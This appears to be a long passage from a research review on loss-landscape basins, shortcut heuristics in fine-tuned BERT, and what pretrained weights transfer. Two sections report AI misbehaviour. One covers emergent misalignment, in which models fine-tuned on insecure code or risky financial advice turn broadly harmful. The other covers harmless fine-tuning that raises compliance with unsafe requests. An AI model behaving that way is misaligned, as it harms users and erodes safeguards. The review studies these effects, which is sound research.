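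The data do not show that the basin causes the strategy, except in the trivial sense that a model's weights determine both. The claim worth testing is that a barrier stops a run from reaching a strategy it would otherwise have adopted. To test this, one could push a run across the barrier partway through training, change nothing else, and see whether its HANS accuracy came to match that of runs on the other side. In the closest experiment so far, Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. The convexity gaps shrank dramatically, but the distribution of HANS accuracy shifted only slightly. One would expect a larger shift if barriers kept some models on the heuristic strategy, though this procedure alters more than the barriers.

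### Few replications

Few studies since 2022 have tested the link directly. Brown and colleagues did the closest follow-up, but they used the same 100 models, so their work extends the original finding without replicating it. They also did not check whether internal features alone would recover the clusters.

Other work is relevant to parts of the claim. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* found that image classifiers deliberately trained to use different cues were not linearly connected. This supports the converse, that models with different strategies are separated by a barrier. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, models along the whole line between two seeds kept a specialist skill, with accuracy between 82.3% and 86.0%. This would be expected if linearly connected models share a strategy, but both runs had been trained to have the skill. For another pair of seeds, the endpoints gave different answers in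 8.3% of cases, while the midpoint differed from each of them in only 4% to 5%. The behavior changed gradually along the line, with at most a slight drop in accuracy.

Attempts to extend the result to other pretrained models mostly failed. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, showed no clear clusters. Juneja and colleagues also compared four sizes of BERT, interpolating between models from the top, middle and bottom of the HANS ranking. In the smallest, barriers separated models of every kind, including those with similar HANS scores. In BERT-large, which has about three times as many weights as the model in the main experiments, the barriers disappeared, even between the best and worst models on HANS. The appendix does not include the gap between those models' HANS scores. But if the gap was anywhere near as large as in the main experiments, then BERT-large has one basin that contains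 both strategies, and we could not use a model's basin to predict how it generalizes.

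## What decides which strategy a fine-tuning run adopts?

The 100 BERT runs on MNLI differed only in their random seeds, so chance decided which strategy each run adopted. But changing the checkpoint, the training data or the fine-tuning procedure can make a strategy more common or remove the division into groups.

### When a run settles

Late in training on QQP, heuristic models near the cluster boundary drifted toward the generalizing cluster, while central models moved further into their own cluster. Juneja and colleagues infer from this that basins are separate local minima that trap training runs, and that one could tell early in training which heuristic a model will end up with.

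Trapping is a reasonable explanation, but not the only one. The learning rate declined through most of each run, so every model moved less and less. The models' positions relative to the clusters are also based on convexity gaps. If barriers grow as training continues, as they did between LoRA specialists, the central models will look more settled whether or not anything holds them in place. A stronger test would be to restart a central heuristic model at a higher learning rate and see whether it stays.

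The evidence concerns the later part of training, so it does not establish the claim about early detection. A model could stay in its cluster throughout that period even if its cluster was not yet determined at the start. If early detection does work, a developer would not need a diagnostic set, because convexity gaps computed from training loss also predict HANS accuracy. They would still need other runs for comparison.

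### RoBERTa has barriers but no clear clusters

RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters, even though Juneja and colleagues found barriers between its MNLI runs about as high as those between BERT runs. The RoBERTa models also did considerably better than the BERT models on the HANS lexical-overlap pairs.

The researchers suggest that BERT's clusters may indicate that a model could still benefit from more pretraining. Perhaps longer pretraining makes word order nearly as easy to use as word overlap. Few runs would then ignore word order, and the remaining barriers would separate models that differ in some other way. Whatever the reason, two models separated by a barrier of a given height evidently need not differ on HANS.

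However, RoBERTa's pretraining differs from BERT's in more than length. It used larger batches and about ten times as much text, and it left out one of BERT's two pretraining tasks, judging whether one passage follows another. MNLI also requires the model to judge how two passages are related, so dropping that task could matter by itself.

Comparing checkpoints from a single pretraining run would isolate the effect of pretraining length. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned such checkpoints of BERT, but they used only two runs per result, too few to look for clusters.

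### Training the output layer first

Juneja and colleagues found that training BERT's output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network shrank the convexity gaps and nearly removed the clusters. Only a slight outlier remained where there had been two groups.

The procedure comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). A new output layer starts with random weights, so it makes large errors at first. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces these errors by changing the whole network, including features that were already good. These features change mainly for inputs like the training data, and the output layer adapts to the changed features. It then no longer suits the features of other inputs, which have changed less.

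Kumar and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with two linear layers. A small example in the same spirit suggests why it could also produce separate basins. Suppose each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is 3x₁ + 4x₂. The network computes

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where v is the output layer and b₁ and b₂ are pretrained weights of 0.6 and 0.8. These are ideal, since setting v to 5 gives the correct answer for every input. But suppose x₂ is zero in all the training examples. Training then only requires vb₁ = 3, and it never changes b₂. When the gradient steps are very small, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value, which determines where each run ends.

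| Procedure | Initial v | Final v | Final b₁ | Answer when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Answer when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 1 | 1.83 | 1.64 | 3 | 1.46 |
| Fine-tune everything | −1 | −1.83 | −1.64 | 3 | −1.46 |
| Output layer first | 1 or −1 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |

Both runs of ordinary fine-tuning fit the training data perfectly, but they produce opposite outputs when only x₂ is present. A loss barrier also separates them. Halfway along the line between them, v and b₁ are both zero, so the network outputs 0 where it should output 3. Training the output layer first fits the data perfectly before the other weights can change, and all runs end at the same point.

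Real networks are much less extreme, but Juneja and colleagues give a similar reason for their result. Training an output layer on frozen features is a convex problem, so every run should reach roughly the same output layer before full fine-tuning starts. They add that the resulting models are more alike, so ensembling them helps less.

The random output layer can't be the only cause of separate basins, though. The CoLA runs all started with the same output layer and differed only in the order of the training examples, yet one still ended up in a different basin from the rest.

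Training the output layer before fine-tuning the whole model barely changed the HANS scores, although Kumar and colleagues had seen much larger benefits on images. Across their ten datasets, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% out-of-distribution, while training only the output layer averaged 83% and 66%. Training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 percentage point in-distribution and 10 out-of-distribution.

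Distorted features may not be the main problem on HANS, which could explain the difference. MNLI contains few examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, so an output layer trained alone could learn the same shortcut. Kumar and colleagues also found cases with weaker pretrained features, or with test data close to the training data, where ordinary fine-tuning did better out-of-distribution than training only the output layer.

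### How easily a model can use each feature

A model that takes a shortcut may still have the information needed to avoid it. Simple classifiers can recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal features with over 90% accuracy, yet fine-tuned BERT often ignores this information on HANS. Lovering, Jha and colleagues proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021) that whether a model uses the right feature depends on how easy that feature is to extract compared with the shortcut, and on how much of the training data contradicts the shortcut.

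They measured difficulty by minimum description length, or MDL. Imagine sending someone the labels for a feature in successive blocks, when they already have the inputs. A model trained on the earlier blocks predicts the labels in the next one, and the better its predictions, the fewer bits are needed to correct them. A feature that the model learns quickly therefore has a low MDL. The relative extractability of the correct feature is

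MDL(shortcut) / MDL(correct feature)

so a higher value means that the correct feature is easier to learn relative to the shortcut.

In a first test, a small network trained from scratch labelled sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was whether a 2 appeared. When the correct feature was whether a 1 appeared, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned the correct rule even when only 0.1% of training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the correct feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of examples contradicted it.

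Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of a correct feature and a shortcut. In one pair, the correct feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of training examples that had to contradict the shortcut for the model to reach nearly perfect performance. This share tended to be smaller when the correct feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the correct feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models used it even if nothing in the training data contradicted the shortcut.

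This gives a plausible account of MNLI, where only about 11% of the pairs to which the lexical-overlap rule applies contradict it. The proportion was about 10% in one of the intermediate settings of the grammar experiments, where 5% of all examples contradicted the shortcut and it applied to about half of them. The comparison is loose, because the lexical-overlap rule applies to less than 1% of MNLI, a much smaller share than in those experiments.

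However, relative extractability can't explain why two BERT runs differ, because both start from the same checkpoint with the same features. It could explain why both strategies occur. If neither strategy is much easier to learn than the other, small differences in the output layer or the order of the examples might determine which one a run adopts. If one were much easier, nearly every run would adopt it. This would also fit RoBERTa, but testing it would require measuring relative extractability on MNLI for both models and running many seeds at each value.

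Lovering and colleagues also caution that they did not establish causation. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, before fine-tuning to make syntactic features easier to extract. As its title indicates, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning.

### Do heuristic and generalizing strategies compete inside a model?

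In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested whether heuristic and syntactic strategies compete inside BERT, and found that the generalizing strategy is built on top of the heuristic one. If the two were rivals, we might expect a partly trained network to contain both, each in its own set of components, until one won. Researchers have used this kind of competition to explain why some small networks suddenly start to generalize.

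They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then searched for subnetworks, smaller sets of attention heads and other layers that could reproduce the full model's answers. They replaced components outside the set with their average activity, which removes any information about the particular input. They repeated the search with 12 seeds, first removing half of the components and then 70%.

With half removed, all the subnetworks stayed within 3 percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely. One scored 41.4% on pairs with subject and object swapped and 18.0% on the constituent pairs with "if", while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. So a single fine-tuned model contains subnetworks that differ about as much on HANS as separate runs do. With 70% removed, nearly all the subnetworks followed the heuristics almost completely.

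Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that did not generalize at all, whereas 12 random selections of 30% of the heads would almost never share even one. This overlap is evidence against the strategies competing, because competing strategies should have had subnetworks with few components in common. Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, as a word-overlap heuristic requires.

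Removing these heads should therefore have made the model less dependent on the heuristic, but it often did the opposite:

| Heads removed from the full model | MNLI | Subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the core, on average | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three core heads, in layers 2 to 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns simple features such as word overlap, then generalizes by adding heads that use the output of the earlier heads. Consistent with this, accuracy on MNLI levels off early in fine-tuning, accuracy on HANS starts to rise much later, and the same nine heads are already in the subnetworks just before that rise.

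They also measured effective size, the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the full model's. If subnetworks compete, effective size should fall when a compact generalizing one takes over, but on HANS it rose steeply. Some of this rise comes from the measure itself, because before the model generalizes, it scores so low on these pairs that even a small heuristic subnetwork can match it. It is more telling that, after training, no subnetwork with more than 30% of its components removed generalized as well as the full model.

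All of these subnetworks come from one fine-tuned model, so the experiment does not establish that separate runs share the nine heads. Pruning models from both MNLI clusters would test this. The stitching experiments of Brown and colleagues provide some indirect support for sharing, since heuristic and generalizing models could exchange their early layers with little loss of accuracy. The three heads in the last row of the table are all in early layers. Five of the nine heads also appear in every subnetwork of a model fine-tuned on QQP, so BERT may already have had heads for detecting repeated words before fine-tuning.

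If this account also applies to separate runs, a heuristic run may never have added the later components, rather than having learned a competing solution. That would make it harder to explain why a barrier separates the two kinds of model, or why the central heuristic models did not cross it during training. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but they warn that models with 7 billion or more weights may generalize differently.

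### Variation between seeds in more recent studies

Fine-tuning results depend on the seed, but a large spread between runs does not necessarily mean they follow different strategies. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On one version of the RTE inference dataset, accuracy across seeds averaged 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.2 percentage points.

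Three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3% would give exactly these figures. RTE has two possible answers, so 47.3% is close to chance, and two of the runs probably failed to learn the task at all. On the version of RTE in an older collection of tasks, the runs averaged 84.0%.

Scores were much more stable on large datasets. On QQP, the standard deviation was only 0.07 percentage points, yet two runs disagreed on 4% of the questions on average. Zhou and colleagues used only ordinary test data, so these disagreements may or may not reflect different strategies.

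In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then tested out-of-distribution behavior by giving the models 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply substantially more often in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

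Some of that difference is noise from randomly sampling the models' responses. But with 440 requests, sampling should give each score a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, so five scores would typically span less than 0.05. The seed therefore probably had a real effect, although this was the widest spread among many comparisons. The scores don't suggest two separate groups, but five runs would be too few to reveal them.

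The training data mattered far more than the seed. Llama was much less harmful when Fraser and colleagues trained it on its own answers than when they trained it on the original answers to the same questions.

### Narrow and broad misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment provides a current example of one dataset with two solutions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice, can have the same effect. A model could fit the financial data with a narrow solution, giving bad advice only about money, or with a broad one, becoming harmful in general. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to find the broad solution.

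Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues had found the broad solution much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the model, and a stable one withstands small disturbances. This resembles the argument about extractable features, since fine-tuning again favors what the model can learn most easily. Here, though, the easier solution generalizes more widely, which is the undesirable outcome.

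Zhang and colleagues then looked for other local minima where the model was less broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with LoRA, using several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues had used a similar schedule to drive image models out of the pretrained basin. Among pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, Zhang and colleagues calculated the largest difference in alignment score.

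That difference was small and kept shrinking as they tested the models on more questions, as expected if it were mostly noise. Across the runs, misalignment generally rose as the training loss fell. The paper acknowledges that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are all broadly misaligned. The search covered only one model and one dataset. Changing the schedule doesn't reward a narrow solution, so one could exist even if none of these runs reached it.

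*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the phenomenon. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on response length in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. They were evidently not stuck with either behavior, whereas the central BERT models were stuck in their clusters. But the training data, and therefore the loss surface, changed with each change of behavior, so the cycles are not evidence about barriers.

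No published study appears to have measured linear connectivity between a narrow and a broad solution. One could train both from the same checkpoint and measure the loss on the financial data along the straight line between their weights. A barrier would mean that the narrow solution lies in a separate basin, at least along that line, and a run that reached it might stay there. If the loss fell steadily toward the broad solution, ordinary training could move a run from the narrow solution to the broad one.

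The mixtures would also need testing on unrelated questions, because low loss on the financial data does not measure how broadly misaligned they are. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the ability to interpolate between networks is only loosely related to how similarly they behave.

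## Do pretrained weights transfer reusable features or low-level statistics?

Pretrained weights appear to transfer both reusable features and low-level statistics. Most of the gain in accuracy on a new task comes from reusing features learned in pretraining, such as detectors for edges, textures or grammatical relations. Part of the gain in training speed remains even when the new images contain no recognizable shapes, so it has a simpler source. This could be a similarity between the pixel values of the old and new images, or just weights whose scale makes training easier.

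The difference matters for shared basins because a checkpoint that supplied only well-scaled weights would be much like a good random initialization. Networks trained from the same random initialization usually end up with a loss barrier between them.

### Shuffling the target images

Neyshabur and colleagues studied this question with the same ResNet-50 networks and target datasets they used for interpolation. Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy most on DomainNet's real photographs, which look most like ImageNet. It also helped with chest X-rays and quickdraw doodles, where one would expect less feature reuse, and it sped up training on every dataset.

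To remove the reusable features, they cut each target image into equal square blocks and shuffled the blocks at random. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels, so a block size of 224 left them intact. Smaller blocks break up objects first, then their parts, then edges and textures. Single-pixel blocks preserve only the image's collection of colors. In the most extreme version, the red, green and blue values moved independently and could land in a different channel, so even the colors were lost. For each version, they compared networks that started from pretrained weights with ones that started from random weights. They turned off the usual random cropping and flipping, which make no sense for shuffled images.

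They expressed the advantage of pretraining as a share of the pretrained network's accuracy:

relative advantage = 100 × (accuracy from pretrained weights − accuracy from random weights) / accuracy from pretrained weights

On intact clipart, the two accuracies were 74.3% and 57.9%, which gives a relative advantage of 22%.

Pretrained and randomly initialized networks both became less accurate as the blocks shrank. The relative advantage of pretraining also shrank on real photographs and clipart, as one would expect if the pretrained detectors had less to detect, but it did not decline on quickdraw. Pretrained networks learned about equally fast at every block size, while randomly initialized networks slowed down drastically with smaller blocks, so the speed advantage persisted even when nothing visual was left to reuse.

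Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that feature reuse is very important but that "low-level statistics" also help, especially with training speed. They chose this term because shuffling an image's pixels preserves only the distribution of pixel values.

The quickdraw result is weaker than it looks, because a relative advantage can stay large when both networks do badly. Accuracies of 5% and 4% would give a relative advantage of 20%, almost the same as on intact clipart, although they differ by only one percentage point. The measure of learning speed is also indirect. It averages training accuracy over all 100 epochs of the DomainNet runs, so it mixes how fast a network learns with how well it eventually fits the training images.

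### Input statistics or well-scaled weights?

Shuffling the images separates visual structure from everything else that pretraining might provide, but it doesn't separate those other effects from one another. Because shuffling changes only the images, every pretrained network in the experiment still had both its learned features and the scale of its learned weights.

The lasting speed advantage therefore has two possible explanations. The network may have adapted to the range of pixel values in ImageNet, which the shuffled images largely share. Or its weights may be of a size that lets signals and gradients pass through many layers without growing or shrinking much, which would help with almost any input. Small differences in scale compound in a deep network. Multiplying a gradient by 1.1 at each of 50 layers would make it about 117 times as large, while multiplying it by 0.9 would leave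 about 0.5% of it.

Liu and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in their ResNet-50 networks. In a randomly initialized network, the gradient grew quickly as it passed back from the output to the early layers, while in a pretrained one it stayed stable. The pretrained weights kept it stable partly by damping the directions in which the gradient was strongest. Random weights of the same overall size would not reproduce that damping, so "scale" may be too simple a description.

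Another of their experiments suggests that having seen similar pixel values before does little to improve accuracy. They trained one ResNet-50 to recognize the objects in Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, and another to identify the color of the upper part of the same photographs. Then they fine-tuned both on Webcam, a small object-recognition dataset. Pretraining on objects improved accuracy considerably, but pretraining on color was no better than starting from random weights. Both networks had seen the same pixels, so the benefit must have come from what the first one learned from its labels.

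Two details of the shuffling experiment may also have exaggerated the speed advantage. First, the networks had no batch normalization, which normally keeps signals at a steady size. They used a special initialization to compensate, but random starting weights may still have been a greater handicap than usual. Second, pretrained networks generally did better at a learning rate of 0.02 and networks trained from scratch at 0.1, so any comparison of their speed depends partly on the rates chosen.

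### Keeping the scale and discarding the features

A more direct test keeps the scale of the pretrained weights but destroys their arrangement, and with it the pretrained features. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) did this before the shuffling experiment, using chest X-rays from CheXpert and about 250,000 photographs of the retina. It replaced the weights in each layer of an ImageNet-pretrained network with random draws from a normal distribution that had the same mean and variance as that layer's weights.

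Networks that started with random weights matching the mean and variance of the pretrained weights learned faster than networks with ordinary random weights on the retinal images and on four of the five chest conditions. Networks that started with the pretrained weights shuffled within the network learned about as fast, so the distribution of the weights seems to matter little beyond its mean and variance. The effect was weaker in smaller networks, perhaps because they have fewer layers through which a badly scaled signal can grow or fade.

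The scale also recovered some of the accuracy when there were few training images. The table shows ResNet-50's AUC for detecting diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist's attention.

| Training images | Ordinary random weights | Random weights with pretrained scale | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

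With 10,000 images, scale alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 percentage points that pretraining added, or about 73%. With 50,000, it recovered about half of a gain of only 0.4 points, and with 100,000, pretraining added almost nothing. On the full dataset, pretraining raised the AUC from 96.4% to 96.7%.

Raghu and colleagues found some feature reuse, mainly in the earliest layers. They copied pretrained weights into the first part of a ResNet-50, randomly initialized the rest, and counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 91%. As they copied more layers, the largest single gain in speed came from the first convolution. Many of its filters are Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. Gabor filters generated from a formula and scaled to match the learned ones worked just as well. The features reused from that layer were therefore generic enough to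 specify without pretraining.

Reusing the pretrained weights only up to the second block of layers, and halving the channels in the later blocks, matched full transfer in speed and accuracy. This suggests that the later pretrained layers contributed little to these tasks.

### Where features matter more

The medical datasets in *Transfusion* are large and look very little like ImageNet, so feature reuse may be unusually hard to find in them. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on five medical datasets with four kinds of network, including DeiT, a vision transformer. Unlike a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, which applies the same small filters across the image, a vision transformer has to learn that neighboring parts of an image belong together.

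The table shows mean test scores over five runs. Higher is better, but the measure differs between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and number of images | ResNet-50: random | ResNet-50: scale only | ResNet-50: pretrained | DeiT: random | DeiT: scale only | DeiT: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, 3,662 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
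| Mammograms, 10,239 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| Skin lesions, 25,331 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays, 224,316 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| Lymph-node tissue, 327,680 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

On the three smaller datasets, ResNet-50 gained a good deal from pretraining, and scale accounted for at most 37% of the gain. On the skin lesion dataset, the most similar of the five to ImageNet, scale alone did worse than ordinary random weights. DeiT benefited from pretraining on every dataset and got little or nothing from scale. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that feature reuse is important in nearly all cases, and that *Transfusion* had found an exception.

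They also say that for convolutional networks on the two largest datasets, the small remaining benefit comes mostly from scale. Their scores support this only for ResNet-50 on lymph-node tissue. Scale alone was no better than an ordinary random start for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, or for Inception, an older convolutional network, on either dataset. However, these scores measure final accuracy, while the main finding about scale in *Transfusion* was about training speed.

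The two papers' results differ most on small sets of retinal photographs. With ResNet-50, scale recovered about 73% of the benefit in the first paper and 7% in the second. The papers used different images, training settings and scoring methods, and the second had about a third as many images, so the difference has no single obvious cause.

To find which layers' features are reused, Matsoukas and colleagues copied the pretrained weights up to a certain depth and gave the later layers random weights at the pretrained scale. In DeiT, copying the early layers raised accuracy sharply, and copying the first five blocks worked about as well as copying all 12. Without pretrained weights, DeiT's early layers did not learn to attend to nearby parts of the image. In convolutional networks on the smaller datasets, every additional pretrained layer helped a little. Which layers hold reusable features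 therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task.

### Rewinding one layer at a time

Another way to look for reuse is to undo training in a single layer. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained networks from random weights, then reset one layer to its initial values and tested the network without further training. They called the layer critical if accuracy collapsed and ambient if it barely changed.

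In a small network trained on MNIST digits, only the first hidden layer was critical. Resetting any other layer to its initial random weights did little harm, but giving it new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. The network evidently still used these layers and had come to rely on their particular initial weights. The critical layers in VGG networks were also near the input, while those in ResNets were spread out, often where the image changes resolution. How far a layer's weights had moved in training did not predict whether it was critical.

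Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, turned this test into a number. A module is roughly one layer of weights. Move it back along the straight line toward its initial weights, so that it keeps only a fraction α of the change it made in training, and add random noise of standard deviation σ to each weight. Then

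criticality = smallest value of (α × distance moved in training / σ)²

where α and σ can each range from 0 to 1, as long as the average training error stays below a chosen limit. The criticality is low if the module can go most of the way back and tolerate a lot of noise. Suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10. If one still works at α = 0.2 with σ = 0.1, its criticality is at most 400. If the other works only down to α = 0.9, with σ no higher than 0.05, its criticality is 32,400.

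In a fine-tuned network, the initial weights are the pretrained ones, so a module has low criticality if the network would still perform well with that module's pretrained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues applied a modified version of the measure to ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on CheXpert. Modules closer to the output were more critical, which they take as a sign that early layers hold general features and later layers specialize in the target task. The output layer was also critical, but it had to change because it started from random weights.

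The first convolution was an exception to the pattern, since it was also critical. It probably has to adapt to how X-rays look before later layers can reuse anything. In networks trained from scratch, the path back to the initial weights narrowed partway along and then widened again. Neyshabur and colleagues leave open whether the module had moved from one basin to another at the narrow point.

Low criticality also does not prove reuse, because the ambient layers in the MNIST network started from random weights and had no pretrained features to keep. A fair test must compare layers that started from pretrained weights to layers that started from random weights of the same scale. Matsoukas and colleagues did this and found that networks with pretrained weights generally had fewer critical layers. The difference was smallest for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and lymph-node tissue, where pretraining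 had helped least. Neyshabur and colleagues' criticality results come from ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, so they are rather weak evidence about feature reuse.

The similarity of features before and after fine-tuning has the same weakness. Raghu and colleagues found that the early layers of large networks change little in training even when they start from random weights. A fine-tuned layer can therefore resemble its pretrained version because fitting the new task didn't require changing it.

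### Fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints

Features and scale may also emerge at different points in pretraining. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned networks from checkpoints saved throughout an ImageNet run. The gain in training speed leveled off around epoch 10 on all three DomainNet datasets. Accuracy on quickdraw leveled off at about the same time, but accuracy on real photographs and clipart kept improving until around epoch 60.

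This fits the shuffling results fairly well. Training speed depends on something the model gains early in pretraining, and shuffling the images does not disturb it. Accuracy on photographs depends on features that take longer to learn and that apparently help little on doodles.

A checkpoint's ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of how useful it would be for fine-tuning. Accuracy jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the learning rate dropped, but fine-tuning from epoch 29, 30 or 31 gave about the same result. A lower learning rate lets a network settle further into the low-loss region it has already reached, and fine-tuning at a fresh, higher rate may undo this.

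Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the leveling-off occurs because early checkpoints lie outside the basin of the final pretrained network and later ones lie inside it, where further pretraining adds little. This is an inference, because they did not report interpolating between early and late checkpoints, or between models fine-tuned from them. A single moment of entry also cannot explain both patterns, since the gain in speed came by about epoch 10 but accuracy on photographs kept rising until about epoch 60.

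In the stability test of Frankle and colleagues, ResNet-50 became stable on ImageNet after 18 passes through the data, which falls between the other two times. But the networks and training settings differed, and two copies trained from the same checkpoint can end up connected to each other without being connected to the network that the original run would have produced.

Longer pretraining can reduce accuracy on the downstream task. Liu and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, and fine-tuned it to recognize bird species. Accuracy on birds rose sharply with the first epochs of pretraining and then fell, even though accuracy on food kept improving. Food-101 is much narrower than ImageNet, so the later epochs may have taught the network details that are useful only for food.

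A direct test of what keeps fine-tuned models in one basin would be to discard more and more of the pretrained weights' structure until barriers appear. Neyshabur and colleagues proposed a similar test as future work, in which they would keep only the largest singular values of each weight matrix and the corresponding singular vectors, then check whether fine-tuning still ended in the same basin.

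### Pretraining language models on meaningless data

Researchers can remove all subject matter from a language model's pretraining by using made-up symbols. Several groups tried this in 2021 and 2022, each on its own kind of task. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (Wu, Li and Liang, 2022) compared these groups' methods on six tasks, using a T5 model with 60 million weights. The tasks were summarizing news, answering questions about a passage, translating requests or questions into formal queries (two tasks), translating Java into C#, and working out which chemicals could produce a given compound.

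For each task, they calculated how much of the benefit of ordinary pretraining a method recovered:

share recovered = (score with the method − score from random weights) / (score of pretrained T5 − score from random weights)

The table shows the average share over the six tasks.

| Source of the starting weights | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| T5's usual pretraining on web text, 524,000 steps | 100% |
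| Wikipedia text, 10,000 steps | 77% |
| LIME, which involves substituting symbols according to rules | 67% |
| Set, which involves removing repeated symbols from a sequence | 65% |
| Matching nested brackets | 49% |
| Summarizing nonsense documents | 47% |
| Copying a sequence | 46% |
| Random weights with the means and standard deviations of the Set model | 39% |
| Random weights with one lower value for the scaling before attention | 21% |

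The synthetic pretraining task Set removes repeated tokens, turning "a a c b a b" into "a c b". Although the task involves no grammar or meaning, it did about as well as LIME, which was modeled on three forms of logical reasoning. Random weights with the same statistics as the Set model's weights recovered 39% of the benefit of standard pretraining, three fifths of what the Set model recovered. Changing only one number, the initial scale of the signals entering the attention layers, recovered 21%.

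The averages can mislead because ordinary pretraining raised the score by only about 4 or 5 percentage points on the Java and chemistry tasks, so a gain of 2 points there counts as much as a gain of roughly 30 points in reading comprehension. The result for the scaling value also suggests that T5's usual random initialization suits these tasks badly, so some of the apparent benefit of pretraining may come from correcting that initialization.

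Synthetic data was also less efficient than text. The model trained on Wikipedia for 10,000 steps, about 2% of T5's usual pretraining, did better on average than any model trained on synthetic data. It also did better on the Java and chemistry tasks, which are not in ordinary language.

More recent work trains models on artificial data before ordinary text, a procedure known as pre-pretraining. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained a one-billion-parameter model on a formal language, a set of symbol strings that follow exact rules. The model then needed 33% fewer tokens in total to match the loss of a model trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of natural language alone. The most useful formal languages had dependencies between distant symbols, like those between words in a sentence, but were simple enough for a transformer to process. Attention heads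 learned from the formal language remained crucial when the model was tested on English grammar, which is good evidence that it reused particular structures and not just well-scaled weights.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data generated by simple algorithms, such as sorting a sequence or removing duplicates. This procedural data equalled only 0.1% to 0.3% of the ordinary training data. The models then reached the same loss with 55% of the original data for web text, 67% for computer code and 86% for written mathematics problems. Before moving on to real data, they replaced the token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual symbols, with random values, so the benefit could not have come from anything the models had learned about particular symbols.

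This does not contradict the finding about Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues compared synthetic data with natural text as the only pretraining before a task, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained on a small amount of synthetic data before much larger amounts of text or code. Starting with synthetic data can reduce the amount of text or code needed afterward, even if it would be a poor replacement for all of it.

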